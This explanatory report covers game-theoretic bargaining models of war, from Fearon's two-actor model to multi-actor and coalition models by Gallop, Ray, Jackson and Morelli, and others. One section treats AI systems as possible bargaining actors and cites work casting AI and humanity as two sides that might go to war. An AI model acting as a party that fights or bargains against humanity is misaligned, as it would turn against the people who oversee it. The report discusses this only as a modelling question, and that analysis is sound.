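# Bargaining and war among many actors: from states to AI agents

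## What does the bargaining model say about two actors, and who are the actors when AI is involved?

The bargaining model of war is a simple mathematical model that political scientists and economists use to study why wars happen. Two parties want the same thing, such as a province, an oil field or control over some policy, and they can either divide it by agreement or fight over it. Fighting destroys something, so some agreement should exist that would leave both of them better off than a war. The theory tries to explain why they fail to reach it. Most later work starts from the version that the political scientist James Fearon set out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), where he asked how leaders who correctly estimate the losses from war could still end up fighting.

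In this report, an actor is any party that can bargain and fight as a unit. Actors are usually states, but a firm, an armed group or an AI system could also be one. A dyadic model has exactly two actors.

### The model

Call the actors A and B, and let the prize be worth 1. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p, and B wins it with probability 1 − p. Fighting also imposes losses of a on A and b on B, measured in the same units as the prize. War is therefore a costly lottery, with an average payoff of p − a for A and 1 − p − b for B.

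Now suppose they settle, with a share x for A and the rest for B. A prefers this to war if x is more than p − a. B prefers it if 1 − x is more than 1 − p − b, or equivalently if x is less than p + b. So both prefer any share for A between p − a and p + b to war. This interval is the bargaining range. Its width is a + b, the total cost of the war, because settling leaves that amount for the two to divide.

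If p = 0.5 and war costs each side 0.1, each side expects 0.4 from fighting. Together they expect 0.8, and the other 0.2 is lost to the costs of war. The bargaining range runs from 0.4 to 0.6. An even split lies in the middle, but even a deal that gave A only 0.42 would be better for A than fighting.

A stronger actor can get a better deal, but both sides still have the same reason to prefer a deal to war. If A would win with probability 0.8, the range of shares for A that both sides prefer to war moves up to between 0.7 and 0.9 and stays just as wide. If A then holds only half of the prize, it can credibly threaten war, and B does best to concede 0.2. B keeps 0.3 that way, while a war would leave it with 0.1 on average.

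The result needs few assumptions. Fearon lists three: both sides know that there is some true probability of victory, neither enjoys gambling for its own sake, and they can divide the prize into shares of any size. He also measures the costs of war relative to the stakes, so they count as high in a war over something trivial, even if few people would die.

This is why war is a puzzle. With p = 0.8, A expects 0.7 from fighting after costs, but A would rather have 0.75 without fighting, and B would rather concede that than fight. So a war isn't explained by showing that the attacker expected to gain more than it would lose. The lack of a world government to stop states from using force doesn't explain it either, because states are still free to settle, and fighting leaves both worse off. Fearon argues that an explanation must show what keeps two actors from finding a settlement inside the range,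 or from keeping to it once they have found it. He examined three possible explanations and considered the third weak.

### Private information

Suppose each side believes that it would win with probability 0.8. Each then insists on at least 0.7 of the prize, and no division satisfies both because the two claims add up to 1.4. Fearon argues that two rational actors with the same information should reach the same estimate. If they disagree, at least one of them must have private information, which is something it knows about its own strength, costs or intentions that the other doesn't. Both would gain by sharing what they know, so private information alone doesn't explain why they fight. They fail to share it because a weak actor does better if it can pass for a strong one.

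Jackson and Morelli (2009), in *The Reasons for Wars*, give an example that fits the numbers above. A is equally likely to be strong, with a 3/4 chance of winning a war, or weak, with a 1/4 chance, and B doesn't know which. War still costs each side 0.1. To be sure of peace, B has to offer 0.65, the least that a strong A would accept. A weak A would also accept this, so B ends up with 0.35 either way. If B offers 0.15 instead, a weak A accepts and B keeps 0.85, but a strong A fights and B expects 0.15. B's average is then 0.5, so it makes the low offer and accepts an even chance of war, even though it is rational and would rather not fight. The safe offer is at least as good for B only when war costs each side 0.25 or more.

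A can't convince B that it is strong just by saying so. If B conceded more to anyone who claimed to be strong, every A would make the claim, and B would learn nothing from it. Fearon sees this problem in the July 1914 crisis. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Three days earlier the German secretary of state had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and such warnings did little to sway the German government. Costly actions, such as mobilising an army, are more convincing because a bluffer might be unwilling to take them, but many of them convince by making war more likely.

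It would help if an actor could prove its strength, and Jackson and Morelli mention weapons tests and military parades as ways to do so. Japan had no such proof in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win a war, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty, provided it struck at once. Claims about the quality of the Japanese army would not have impressed the Russians, and explaining the plan of attack would have ruined it.

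It is less clear how much of war this explains. Fearon concedes that he knows of no clear case in which an opponent's refusal to back down in a crisis led leaders to lower their estimate of their own chances of victory, though leaders very commonly revise their view of an opponent's willingness to fight. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) adds two examples in which learning more about the opponent did not bring a settlement closer, as it should have if uncertainty were the only cause. Civil wars often go on for many years after both sides have learned what the other can do. In 1939, as Britain came to understand Hitler better, it grew more doubtful that any concession it could bear would satisfy him, and it moved towards war.

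### Commitment problems

In a commitment problem, a deal fails because some party would later gain by breaking it and nobody can stop them. This can happen even when everyone is fully informed.

The most important case involves a shift in power. Suppose the prize yields 1 a year for ten years, war has a one-time cost of 1 for each side, and the winner gets all the remaining yield. A and B are evenly matched this year, but from next year A would win with probability 0.8. If B fights now, it expects 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. If B waits, A can give it at most this year's whole yield, worth 1. From next year, A could fight for the remaining nine years' yield and expect 0.8 × 9 − 1 = 6.2, so B can't believe any promise by A to accept less. That leaves B at most 2.8 of the nine, or 3.8 in total, so B does better by attacking now.

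Both would have done better with 5 each than with the 4 each gets from war, but B turns down the even split because A could reopen the deal a year later. This is preventive war, which an actor starts now because it expects its opponent to be stronger later. Powell's general condition is that peace breaks down when the amount the rising side could take by force grows, from one period to the next, by more than a war would destroy. In the example, what A can expect to get by fighting rises from 4 to 6.2, a gain of 2.2, while a war destroys 2. If A's chance of winning had risen only to 0.7, the gain would have been 1.3, and A could have offered B enough to prevent the war.

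Fearon stresses that B fears the peace it will have to accept once A is strong, and needn't fear being attacked. German leaders in 1914 had this kind of worry about the growth of Russian power, and Russia could hardly have committed itself to restraint in the Balkans ten years later. The worry made them more willing to risk war, but Fearon doesn't claim that it alone caused the war, since the Germans seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

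Fearon describes two more commitment problems. One arises when striking first gives a large advantage. If the side that strikes first wins with probability 0.65, and each side's costs of war are again 0.1, each actor can expect 0.55 from a surprise attack. No division of a prize worth 1 gives both of them that much. The other arises when what is in dispute is itself a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some small islands to the Soviet Union, largely because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. Powell argues that all of these commitment problems share the same underlying mechanism, a large and rapid shift in what each side could win by force.

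Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) point out in *The Armed Peace* that this account doesn't specify how fighting solves the problem. In the simple model, the war ends with one side taking everything, so neither side has to trust the other afterwards. Most real wars end differently. Jackson and Morelli, citing Leventoğlu and Slantchev, report that almost 70 percent of conflicts end in a negotiated settlement. A full explanation would have to show why a promise that was worthless before the war is good enough after it.

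### Goods that nobody can divide

Fearon's third possible explanation for war is that the prize can't be divided. For example, only one prince can sit on the throne of Spain, and a dispute over that throne set off the Franco-Prussian War. If the bargaining range runs from 0.4 to 0.6 but the only possible shares are 0 and 1, no available settlement falls within the range.

He accepted the logic but doubted that it explains many wars. Most disputes involve several issues, so an actor that gives up something indivisible can receive something else of value in return (a side payment), as France and Russia did when the United States bought Louisiana and Alaska. Rivals can also take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did over construction contracts. When such arrangements are unthinkable, the cause is usually domestic politics.

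Powell goes further and denies that indivisibility is a separate cause of war. War already amounts to a lottery over the indivisible thing, but the fighting also causes losses to both sides. The two actors could instead hold the lottery without the war, giving A the throne with probability p and B with probability 1 − p. In the running example, each side then expects 0.5 instead of 0.4, so a deal that both prefer to war does exist. But the loser of the draw still has an army and may prefer to use it. Powell compares this to arbitration in a contract dispute, which saves both parties the cost of a trial only if the loser can't go to court anyway. He therefore treats indivisibility as a commitment problem, which reduces Fearon's three explanations for war to two.

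### What the number two does

The model has one opponent, one possible war and one deal to check, and each of these simplifies more than it seems to.

The model has only two actors, so whatever A doesn't get goes to B. No bystander can gain a share while the two exhaust each other, and neither has another partner to turn to. With only one possible war, p can be a single number, though in reality the chance of victory may depend on who else joins. Fearon does mention the intentions of third states, but only as one more thing an actor may know privately about its prospects; the third states don't take part in the bargaining. To check a deal, it's enough to see whether both parties prefer it to fighting. If a third party had its own army, we would also have to check whether it preferred the deal, and whether any pair of actors could do better together.

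Scholars disagree about whether having more than two actors matters for the causes of war. Fearon held that a multipolar world, like any other supposed cause, could lead rational states to war only by creating an information problem or a commitment problem. Jackson and Morelli list bargaining among several parties as a separate cause, and add the case of leaders whose interests differ from their country's.

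A conflict between two named sides may involve more than two actors. Jackson and Morelli treat the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians as multilateral because both sides consist of constituencies that want different things and can undo what others have agreed. Fearon assumed that states are unitary, but acknowledged that domestic politics matters a great deal in practice. Powell describes a case in which factions that can't commit to a division of power at home end up in a foreign war that unitary states would have avoided.

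### The actors in an AI case

When AI is involved, the actors to consider are AI systems that pursue their own goals, the firms that build them, and the states behind the firms. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* is mainly about AIs bargaining with each other, but it also counts diplomacy between national projects to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human abilities) as bargaining in the same sense.

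The three kinds of actor are hard to count because they are nested. A firm runs the AI system on its own computers, and a government may be able to give the firm orders. If it can, a deal the firm signs with a foreign rival holds only as long as the government consents. If it can't, the firm and the state are separate actors, and a treaty between states may not bind the firm building the AI. The useful test of whether several AI systems are one actor is probably whether a promise by one binds the others. A thousand copies of one model might keep each other's bargains and so form a single actor, but they would be many actors if they were loyal to the rival customers they worked for.

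Most existing applications of the bargaining model to AI assume two sides, which leaves open who the actors are. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), Goldstein treats AI and humanity as the two sides, and the AI side can be one powerful agent, a swarm of identical agents or a union of different AIs. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's two main reasons for war to the race for superintelligence and illustrates the logic with two imaginary states, Strongland and Weakville.

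## Can three fully informed actors fail to find a settlement?

When two actors can divide what they are fighting over, some settlement always leaves both better off than a war. Gallop (2016) argues in *More dangerous than dyads* that this stops being true once a third actor takes part. In his model, three states sometimes go to war even though they know everything about each other and will carry out any compromise they all accept.

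### The model

The three players disagree about a policy, such as how far a country may take its nuclear programme. The possible policies lie on a line, and each player has a favourite, called its ideal point. Player 1's ideal point is 0, player 2's is further along and player 3's is furthest. A player loses more the further the final policy is from its ideal point. All three get the same policy, whereas they could divide an oil field. If two players have similar ideal points, both do well when either gets its way.

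Each player also has a strength and a cost of war. Its chance of winning is its strength divided by the total strength of everyone fighting. The winner sets the policy at its own ideal point. A player's total loss is the distance between the policy and its ideal point, plus its cost of war if it fought.

The game starts with an offer, which is a proposed policy. The players then decide at the same time whether to accept it or attack one of the others. If nobody attacks, the offer becomes the policy. If exactly two are at war, the third chooses whether to join. A war among all three is a free-for-all.

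The offer is set by a rule, not by any of the players. If some policies would keep all three at peace, the offer is the middle one of those policies. Otherwise, it is player 2's ideal point. Gallop compares this to a mediator who only wants to avoid war. He chose the rule so that nobody could blame a war in the model on clumsy or greedy bargaining.

### Why two conditions become six

A settlement between two players must give each of them at least what they expect from war. Both compare it with the same war, so the ranges they will accept always overlap.

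With three players, each has two possible targets, so there are six possible attacks. A settlement has to be better than each attack for the player who would make it. Different attacks also lead to different wars with different average results, so the ranges of settlements the players would accept may no longer overlap.

Gallop works through a case in which players 1, 2 and 3 are equally strong and have ideal points of 0, 0.5 and 1 and war costs of 0.125, 0.5 and 0.1. Suppose first that the third player always stays out of a war between the other two. If player 1 attacks player 2, the policy ends up at 0 or 0.5 with equal probability. Player 1 therefore expects a distance of 0.25 from its ideal point, and its war cost brings the loss to 0.375, so it won't accept any policy above 0.375. If player 3 attacks player 1, it expects a distance of 0.5, and its war cost brings the loss to 0.6, so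 it won't accept any policy below 0.4. No policy meets both conditions, so the players can't reach a settlement.

But third players don't always stay out. If player 3 stays out of a fight between players 1 and 2, it can expect a policy far from the one it wants, so it does better by joining. Its entry makes the attack less attractive to player 1, which now expects to lose 0.625. The table gives the results of the same reasoning for all six attacks.

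| Attack | Policies the attacker would accept instead, if the third player stays out | What the third player does | Policies the attacker would accept instead, given that response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 attacks 2 | at most 0.375 | joins | at most 0.625 |
| 1 attacks 3 | at most 0.625 | stays out | at most 0.625 |
| 2 attacks 1 | any | joins | any |
| 2 attacks 3 | any | joins | any |
| 3 attacks 1 | at least 0.4 | stays out | at least 0.4 |
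| 3 attacks 2 | at least 0.65 | joins | at least 0.4 |

Every policy from 0.4 to 0.625 now results in peace. Player 2 never attacks because it would lose so much in a war. Peace here depends entirely on the threat that a war between two players would draw in the third.

### A case with no settlement

In Gallop's other case, the same threat isn't enough. Player 2 is now three times as strong as each of the others, and its ideal point is 0.1, close to player 1's. The cost of war is 0.1 each for players 1 and 3, and still 0.5 for player 2.

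If player 1 attacks player 2, player 3 joins the war. Player 2 then wins with probability 3/5 and the others with probability 1/5 each, so the average policy is 0.26. Player 1 expects to lose 0.36, including the cost of war, so it rejects any policy above 0.36. If player 3 attacks player 1, which is no stronger, player 2 stays out. Player 3 expects to lose 0.6 in that war, so it rejects any policy below 0.4. No policy satisfies both players, so there is war.

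The difficulty in reaching a settlement comes from who can attack whom. Player 1 risks little by fighting a strong neighbour, because a defeat would leave the policy at 0.1, which it would hardly mind. Player 3 would do badly against player 2, but it can attack player 1 instead.

Because no policy works, the offer is player 2's ideal point, 0.1. Player 3 would lose 0.9 by accepting, so it attacks player 1. Player 1's best response is to attack player 2, so all three end up fighting. Player 1 does not object to the offer, but it would lose 0.6 in a duel with player 3 and only 0.36 in a three-way war, which player 2 would probably win.

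Gallop thinks Israel's invasion of Lebanon in 1982 followed this pattern. Israel wanted a friendly government in Lebanon, while Syria wanted one that depended on it. No compromise would have satisfied both, and Syria could neither deter the invasion nor leave it unopposed. Pakistan is his example of a government caught between two other actors. The Pakistani Taliban threatened more bombings if the government helped the United States against militants, and the government risked more American drone strikes if it didn't. Gallop doesn't measure the ideal points or costs in these cases, so they illustrate the model but don't test it.

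### How often the model produces war

Gallop also ran the model for 6,888,000 combinations of ideal points, strengths and costs. War broke out in 75,051 of them, or about 1.1 percent.

Gallop took the combinations from an evenly spaced grid and counted each one equally, but nobody knows how common each is in the world, so the 1.1 percent isn't an estimate of how often real disputes lead to war. Real disputes with more than two parties turn into war far more often than disputes between two. The description of the grid also seems to contain a mistake. Eight values for each cost, four for each strength and 861 pairs of ideal points would make about 28 million combinations. The reported total fits five values for each cost instead of eight, so it isn't clear which costs the 1.1 percent covers.

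The comparisons within the simulation are more useful. War is more common when the ideal points are further apart, except for a dip in the middle of the range. Gallop suggests that a slightly wider spread can give a hesitant third player enough reason to join, which deters the attack. War is also more common when the players are about equally strong, but the effect is small. The share of cases ending in war stays between roughly 0.7 and 1.3 percent, whether strengths are equal or very unequal.

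He then lets two players fight as allies and gives each ally a bonus to its chance of winning, taken from the player fighting alone. A small bonus changes little. A larger one makes war rarer but brings more players into the wars that still happen. With a very large bonus, the model behaves as if there were only two sides, so a peaceful settlement always exists.

### What exactly is missing

War is never the best these three players can do, because for any particular war there is a policy that all three prefer to it. They could adopt the average of the policies the war might produce. That policy is no further from any player's ideal point than the war's outcome would be on average, and adopting it saves the costs of fighting. A small adjustment can then make the player that would have stayed out of the war better off as well.

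In the unequal case, all three prefer any policy between 0.4 and 0.6 to a war between players 1 and 3. They also prefer any policy between 0.16 and 0.36 to the three-way war. But a policy from the higher range gives player 1 a reason to attack player 2, and one from the lower range gives player 3 a reason to attack player 1. No single policy is better than every war someone could start. The economist Debraj Ray had already described this kind of failure in *Multiple Threats to Peace* (2010), where a society can always find payments that make any one conflict not worth fighting, but may have no set of payments that does this for all possible conflicts at once.

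Gallop presents this as a new explanation for war, separate from private information and commitment problems, but that is debatable. His players carry out any compromise they all accept, but they can't promise in advance not to attack. In the unequal case, the three players would lose 0.3, 0.2 and 0.7 under a policy of 0.3. They lose 0.36, 0.7 and 0.84 in the three-way war, so all of them would gain from a binding promise to keep that policy. Without one, player 3 could attack player 1 while the others kept the peace, and expect to lose only 0.6 instead of 0.7. Fearon asked what prevents actors from keeping to a settlement they all prefer to war, and by that standard this looks like a commitment problem, though one that can't arise with only two players.

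Gallop also compares the situation to an indivisible prize, because any policy that satisfies two of the players drives the third to war. Powell's solution to indivisibility, a lottery in place of war, fails here. Players 1 and 3 are at opposite ends of the line, so each cares only about the average policy, and no average can be both at most 0.36 and at least 0.4.

A mistaken belief might even make peace possible. If player 3 wrongly believed that player 1 was a quarter stronger than it is, player 3 would accept any policy above about 0.344, so a policy of 0.35 would keep the peace. Gallop concludes more generally that when no settlement exists under full information, peace may be possible only if an actor is mistaken about who is strong or how extreme the others are. With two actors, uncertainty could only reduce the chance of peace or make no difference.

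### Two assumptions behind the result

Gallop's players can't pay each other. If they could, the unequal case would have a solution. Player 3 needs to lose less than 0.6, and at a policy of 0.35 it loses 0.65. Player 2 could pay it 0.06, reducing player 3's loss to 0.59. Player 1 loses 0.35 at that policy, slightly less than the 0.36 it expects to lose from attacking. Player 2 would lose 0.31 in total, 0.25 from the policy and 0.06 from the payment, whereas it would lose at least 0.7 in any war it started. Without payments, player 2 has no way to help the other two agree, even though it has the most to lose from war.

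The model also assumes that a war between two players settles the policy for the third. In the unequal case, player 3 can beat player 1 and move the policy to 1, while player 2 stands by with three-fifths of the total strength and an ideal point of 0.1. The assumption is plausible if the defeated state controlled the policy. For example, if Pakistan loses a war, the winner may well decide whether Pakistan cooperates with the United States. The assumption is less plausible if the strongest state can refuse to comply. If player 3 could change the policy only by defeating player 2, it would accept anything from 0.225 up, and every policy from 0.225 to 0.36 would keep the peace.

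### Shared policies and divisible prizes

Gallop reports that when three fully informed players bargain over something they can divide among themselves, rather than over policy, some division always keeps the peace. His doctoral dissertation, *Dyads, Rationalist Explanations for War, and the Theoretical Underpinnings of IR Theory* (2015), extends the policy model to any number of players and finds that the results hold and often get stronger. It also finds that disputes over territory are considerably more peaceful than disputes over policy, which he calls surprising because one might expect states to fight harder for their homeland.

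A division is easier to agree on than a policy, partly because the players can change two shares without changing the third. They can give player 3 some of player 2's share of an oil field and leave player 1's share alone, whereas a policy can move towards player 3 only by moving away from player 1. Suppose also that a war between two players puts only their own shares at stake. Players with strengths of 1, 3 and 1 can then agree on shares of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. If player 3 attacks player 1, it has an even chance of winning their combined 0.4, which is worth 0.2 before costs. If it attacks player 2, it has a one in four chance of winning 0.8, also worth 0.2. Player 3 already has 0.2, so neither attack is worth its cost.

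This reassuring result can fail when the odds of victory depend on who fights whom and in what order. *A Bargain Might Not Exist*, a set of slides by Jordan (2015), gives an example based on the First World War. Germany has a one in two chance of overall victory if it can fight France first and then Russia, but only a one in three chance if it must fight both together. France and Russia each have a one in three chance if they fight Germany together and then fight each other. So Germany demands half of the prize and the others demand a third each, which adds up to 7/6 of the prize. Unless the costs of war lower these demands by a total of at least 1/6, no division satisfies everyone.

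Jordan argues that if wars can't end in stalemate, three fully informed actors can fail to find a settlement only when at least one of them would rather fight its enemies one at a time. The usual formula, in which each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total strength, rules out this preference. Gallop uses this formula, and Jordan says that most models with several parties either use it or concentrate on alliances. This may help explain why divisible prizes seem so unlikely to lead to war in these models. In *Multilateral War Bargaining*, for example, Krainin (2014) builds a three-player model with full information in which war never happens, though the threat of it determines who allies with whom.

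Ray concludes that divisible prizes are the dangerous ones, which is the opposite of Gallop's conclusion. In his model, a society can split along several lines, such as class, region or religion, and any of the resulting groups can fight the rest. Everyone is fully informed, and binding payments are possible. A group that fights chooses how much effort to demand from its members, and each extra unit of effort burdens a member more than the last.

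A group that makes up a tenth of the population can expect more from fighting than from an equal division, if the cost of effort rises with its square and fighting destroys none of the prize. If the group wins, it splits the whole prize among few people, so each member puts in three times as much effort as someone on the other side. This gives the group a one-in-four chance of winning. After subtracting the cost of its effort, it expects about 0.156 of the prize, compared with 0.1 under an equal division. If ten such groups make up the society, together they demand 1.56 times the prize. No division can then give all ten enough to prevent a fight, although any one of them could be given enough.

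If the prize is a public good, such as a school system designed for one group, small groups lose this advantage. Each member gets the same benefit however many others share it, so members of a small group have no reason to fight harder than members of a large one. Ray shows that society can then always keep the peace with payments, as long as the opponents in each conflict also want some public good in common.

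Ray and Gallop disagree less than it first appears. Ray's peaceful result for public goods depends on payments, which Gallop's players can't make. Where no payment could compensate people, as may be true of religious supremacy, Ray also expects lasting conflict. For divisible prizes, Ray's result holds only with more than three equal groups, at least with these costs of effort. Each of three equal groups would expect about 0.29 of the prize from fighting the other two, less than its equal share of a third. With four groups the two amounts are the same, and with five or more, each group would expect more from fighting than from an equal share.

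Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Social decision rules are not immune to conflict*, also find that the number of parties matters. In their model, a well-meaning planner tries to replace a contest with a rule that every party prefers to fighting. The planner knows almost everything, but not exactly how fast the cost of effort rises. With four or more parties, this small gap in knowledge means the planner cannot design such a rule.

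There is little historical evidence on which kind of prize is more dangerous. Ray wrote in 2010 that the data were not yet very informative, because nobody had classified conflicts by whether the prize was divisible and whether money could compensate for losing it. In *Groups in conflict*, Mayoral and Ray (2022) developed a related prediction about the size of the groups that fight, with oil as an example of a private prize and political and civil rights as an example of a public one.

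## What if groups of actors can break an agreement together?

In Gallop's model, each player decides alone whether to attack. But two actors can also agree to attack a third and share what they take, so a settlement has to leave no group able to gain by fighting together. In game theory, the core is the set of divisions that no group can improve on by breaking away, and a group that could do better is called a blocking coalition. When the core is empty, every possible division has a blocking coalition.

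### Three equal actors

Suppose A, B and C share a prize worth 1. Any two are certain to defeat the third in a war, but the war destroys 0.2 of the prize, so the winning pair has 0.8 to share.

Under an equal split, A and B hold about 0.67 together. They could get 0.8 by attacking C, or 0.4 each, so they gain by fighting. C could try to satisfy them by accepting only 0.1 and letting them have 0.45 each. But B and C would then hold only 0.55 together. They could attack A and split the 0.8 so that B gets 0.5 and C gets 0.3, which is better for both.

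No other division works either. Each actor belongs to two of the three possible pairs, so the pairs' holdings add up to twice the prize, and the average pair holds two-thirds of it. At least one pair must hold two-thirds or less, and that pair could get 0.8 by fighting. The core is empty unless war destroys at least a third of the prize, in which case an equal split is stable. With two actors, any cost of war was enough to create a bargaining range.

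The same reasoning applies to n equal actors when any m of them are certain to defeat the rest. The m actors with the smallest shares hold at most m/n of the prize between them, and they gain by fighting if a war would leave them more than they hold. Peace is therefore safe only if war would destroy at least 1 − m/n of the prize. With five actors, any three of whom can win, this minimum is 0.4. With ten actors, it is 0.4 if six can win but only 0.1 if it takes nine, because a larger group has to split the spoils more widely. The minimum stays below a half as long as winning takes a majority, but it can be higher if a minority can win by striking first. If any two of ten actors could win by surprise, peace would be safe only if war would destroy at least 0.8 of the prize.

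War can be avoided even when the core is empty. If A and B threaten C together, C would rather give up 0.9 than lose everything, so the pair may get what it wants without fighting. But that settlement won't last, because C can then offer B a better deal against A. War follows if a pair attacks before its victim can win over one of the attackers with a better offer.

Jackson and Morelli use an example like this to explain why they count bargaining among several parties as a fifth reason for war. Their three states are equally powerful, and any two can defeat the third with little loss. Under any agreement the three might sign, at least one state gets a third or more of the total. The other two can refuse to sign, defeat that state and split everything evenly between themselves. Everyone is fully informed, the prize is divisible, and a court could enforce any deal they signed, so none of Fearon's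 explanations seems to apply.

Whether this is a separate cause of war depends on when the actors can make promises. Before anyone knows which pair will form, each actor has a two-in-three chance of being in it and getting 0.4, or about 0.27 on average. That is less than the one-third it would get from an equal split, so all three would gain from a binding ban on ganging up if they could sign it early enough. Once A and B have paired up, they no longer want the ban, so from the earlier date the war looks like a commitment problem.

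It is hard to find a war that shows this mechanism on its own. Jackson and Morelli think that a struggle among many powers helped make the Thirty Years' War hard to settle, but they also blame the difficulty of enforcing a new distribution of power. The parties eventually reached a complicated, self-enforcing agreement, the Peace of Westphalia of 1648.

Jackson and Morelli add that a similar problem can arise inside a single country. Suppose a government has three factions and follows the majority. From best to worst, the first faction ranks the options settlement, truce, war; the second ranks them truce, war, settlement; and the third ranks them war, settlement, truce. Two of the three prefer a settlement to a truce, two prefer a truce to war, and two prefer war to a settlement. Although each faction's ranking is consistent, a majority wants something else whatever the government agrees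 to, so a foreign opponent can't make the government an offer that it will stick to.

### When one actor can be paid to keep the peace

The core isn't always empty when coalitions can win. Suppose A is strong enough that B and C can't win without it, but A still needs one of them to win. If A gets 0.6 and B and C get 0.2 each, then A and B together hold 0.8, as do A and C, and neither pair gains by fighting. The three can keep the peace by giving A a larger share, because every coalition that could win needs A.

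In an earlier version of their study of group size, Mayoral and Ray explain how to tell these cases apart. They call a collection of groups balanced if each group can be given a weight so that, for every actor, the weights of the groups it belongs to add up to 1. The three pairs in the first example are balanced because each actor is in two pairs, and each pair can have a weight of one-half. The pairs AB and AC alone are not balanced. B is only in AB and C is only in AC, so both pairs must have a weight of 1, but then A's weights add up to 2.

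In the 1960s, Olga Bondareva and Lloyd Shapley proved a theorem that uses these weights to test whether the core is empty. The test multiplies what each group in a balanced collection could take by its weight and adds up the results. The core contains at least one division exactly when no balanced collection gives a sum larger than the whole prize. For the three equal actors, the sum is 0.5 × 3 × 0.8 = 1.2, so the core is empty.

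### Private and public prizes again

In Ray's model, what a group can expect from fighting depends on how hard the rest of society fights back. Ray points out that the classical theorems about the core therefore don't apply directly, since they assume that a coalition's prospects depend only on who is in it. Peace fails for a similar reason, though. A group making up a tenth of the population expects 0.156 of a divisible prize from fighting, and with enough such groups, there is no central actor whom society could appease. This takes seven groups, rather than the six Ray gives, because six demand only 0.94 of the prize in total, which society can provide. Six are enough only if the remaining 40 percent can also fight as a group.

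Public goods looked safer in Ray's model, but only because it assumed that a group's opponents in each conflict had some public good in common. Mayoral and Ray drop that assumption. Suppose five equal groups each want a different kind of school system. If one group fights the other four and loses, the winners still disagree about schools. They can build the system that one of them wants and compensate the others, but victory is then worth only a quarter as much to each of them as it would have been to a member of the lone group. With the same cost of effort as before, they put in half as much effort per person as the lone group does.

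The united group therefore has a one-in-three chance of winning, although it makes up only a fifth of the population. If getting its own school system is worth 1 to each member, fighting is worth about 0.22 after subtracting the effort it takes. The best peaceful arrangement is worth 0.2 to everyone if they share its benefits equally, so each of the five groups would rather fight. The figures are the same for five equal groups and a divisible prize. Whether the prize is private or public makes no difference here because a public good unites the attackers but not the defenders. Mayoral and Ray tentatively suggest that the Islamic State had this kind of advantage over its varied opponents.

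Mayoral and Ray studied armed conflicts involving ethnic groups around the world between 1960 and 2006. Group size on its own had no significant relationship with conflict. But smaller groups fought more when their homelands had oil, a prize that each winner has to share, while larger groups fought more where citizens lacked political and civil rights. This fits the theory's claim that the kind of prize determines which groups are willing to fight, but it doesn't test the further claim that a society can face threats from too many groups to satisfy them all.

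### Why some models always find a peaceful division

In Krainin's peaceful, single-period model with three players, a stable arrangement always exists. A stronger ally makes an actor's threat to fight more serious, but it also demands a larger share of what the alliance gets. If an actor does worse in an alliance as its partner's resources grow, it joins the weaker side, which political scientists call balancing. If it does better, it joins the stronger side, which they call bandwagoning.

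Krainin's guarantee depends on assumptions that must exclude the example of the three equal actors, which has no stable division. The difference could be that a pair in that example is certain to win. Suppose instead that a pair's chance of winning equals its share of the total strength, so two of the three equal actors win with probability 2/3. If war destroys 0.2, the pair expects 2/3 × 0.8, or about 0.53, from attacking. This is less than the 0.67 it holds under an equal split, so it has no reason to attack.

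If the actors divide the prize in proportion to their strength, no coalition gains by fighting, however many actors there are and however strength is distributed. Each coalition already holds the share it would expect to win before costs, so any cost of war would leave it worse off.

The risk of a joint attack depends on how much two actors gain by fighting side by side. In the example with three equal actors, a pair does better by attacking the third than by accepting an equal split only if its chance of winning is above 5/6. That could happen if the pair can surround its victim or defeat it before it mobilises. It is less likely if the victim has strong defences or the allies can't coordinate. In the policy disputes Gallop studied, however, a large bonus for allies made war rarer.

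### Would the winners turn on each other?

A and B may gain by defeating C, but if A is stronger than B, B has to consider what will stop A from attacking it once C is gone. *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, 2008) models this problem. In the model, a group with more than half of the total power can eliminate everyone else without losses, but its members can't make binding promises not to eliminate one another later.

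Suppose the three actors have powers of 3, 4 and 5. Any two together have more than half of the total of 12, so they could eliminate the third. But the stronger member of any pair has more than half of the pair's power and would then eliminate the weaker. The weaker member foresees this and refuses to join. All three survive, even though the core would be empty, because no pair can be trusted to last.

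If an actor with a power of 10 joins the three, they can safely combine against it. Together they have 12 of the 22 units of power, and once it is gone they are back in the arrangement that none of them can break. The newcomer can't split them, because it would have more than half of the power in any smaller group it joined, and its partners would expect it to eliminate them next.

This protection exists only when the actors' strengths are unequal in certain ways. Two equal actors can trust each other more, since neither has more than half of their combined power. If the powers are 5, 5 and 6, the two equal actors can safely eliminate the strongest. The three equal actors in the first example have no protection at all because, as Jackson and Morelli note, the two winners can reach a balanced agreement that enforces itself.

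Looking ahead can also make an attack more attractive. Mayoral and Ray argue that if the groups defending the existing order expect to fight each other later, they will value victory less and so resist less. Ray had conjectured that his results would still hold if groups looked further ahead, but he didn't prove it.

*Endogenous Coalition Formation in Contests* (Sánchez-Pagés, 2007) shows that whether universal peace is stable depends on what the others would do after one actor broke it. In the model, actors first form groups and then spend resources competing for a prize. Universal peace is the case where everyone joins one group, which leaves nobody to fight.

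His formulas imply that when three actors would share a prize worth 1 equally, leaving the agreement pays only if the other two continue to cooperate. Peace gives each actor 0.33. If one leaves and the other two stay together, the one that left wins with probability 2/3 and expects about 0.44 after its spending, because each member of the pair is fighting for only half of the prize and so spends less. If the other two also split up, all three compete separately and the one that left expects only 0.11.

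Sánchez-Pagés finds the same pattern more generally. If the remaining members stay together after a departure, the only stable outcome is a contest in which everyone fights alone. If a departure makes the whole group collapse, universal peace can be stable, provided that sharing the prize doesn't reduce its value too much. The threat of collapse is a strong deterrent, but it may not be believable. In another version of the model, the remaining actors choose how to respond, and sometimes they do better by staying together. Peace then fails because the first actor to leave can expect them to do so.

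Sánchez-Pagés describes two models by the economist Michelle Garfinkel that come closer to the original worry. In these models, the members of a winning group have to fight each other over the prize, and actors take this into account when they form groups. Groups of equal or nearly equal size can be stable, but universal peace is not stable when rivalry within groups is strong. So the prospect of a second fight may prevent some coalitions from forming without making everyone willing to share.

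### Why talks can fail without a blocking coalition

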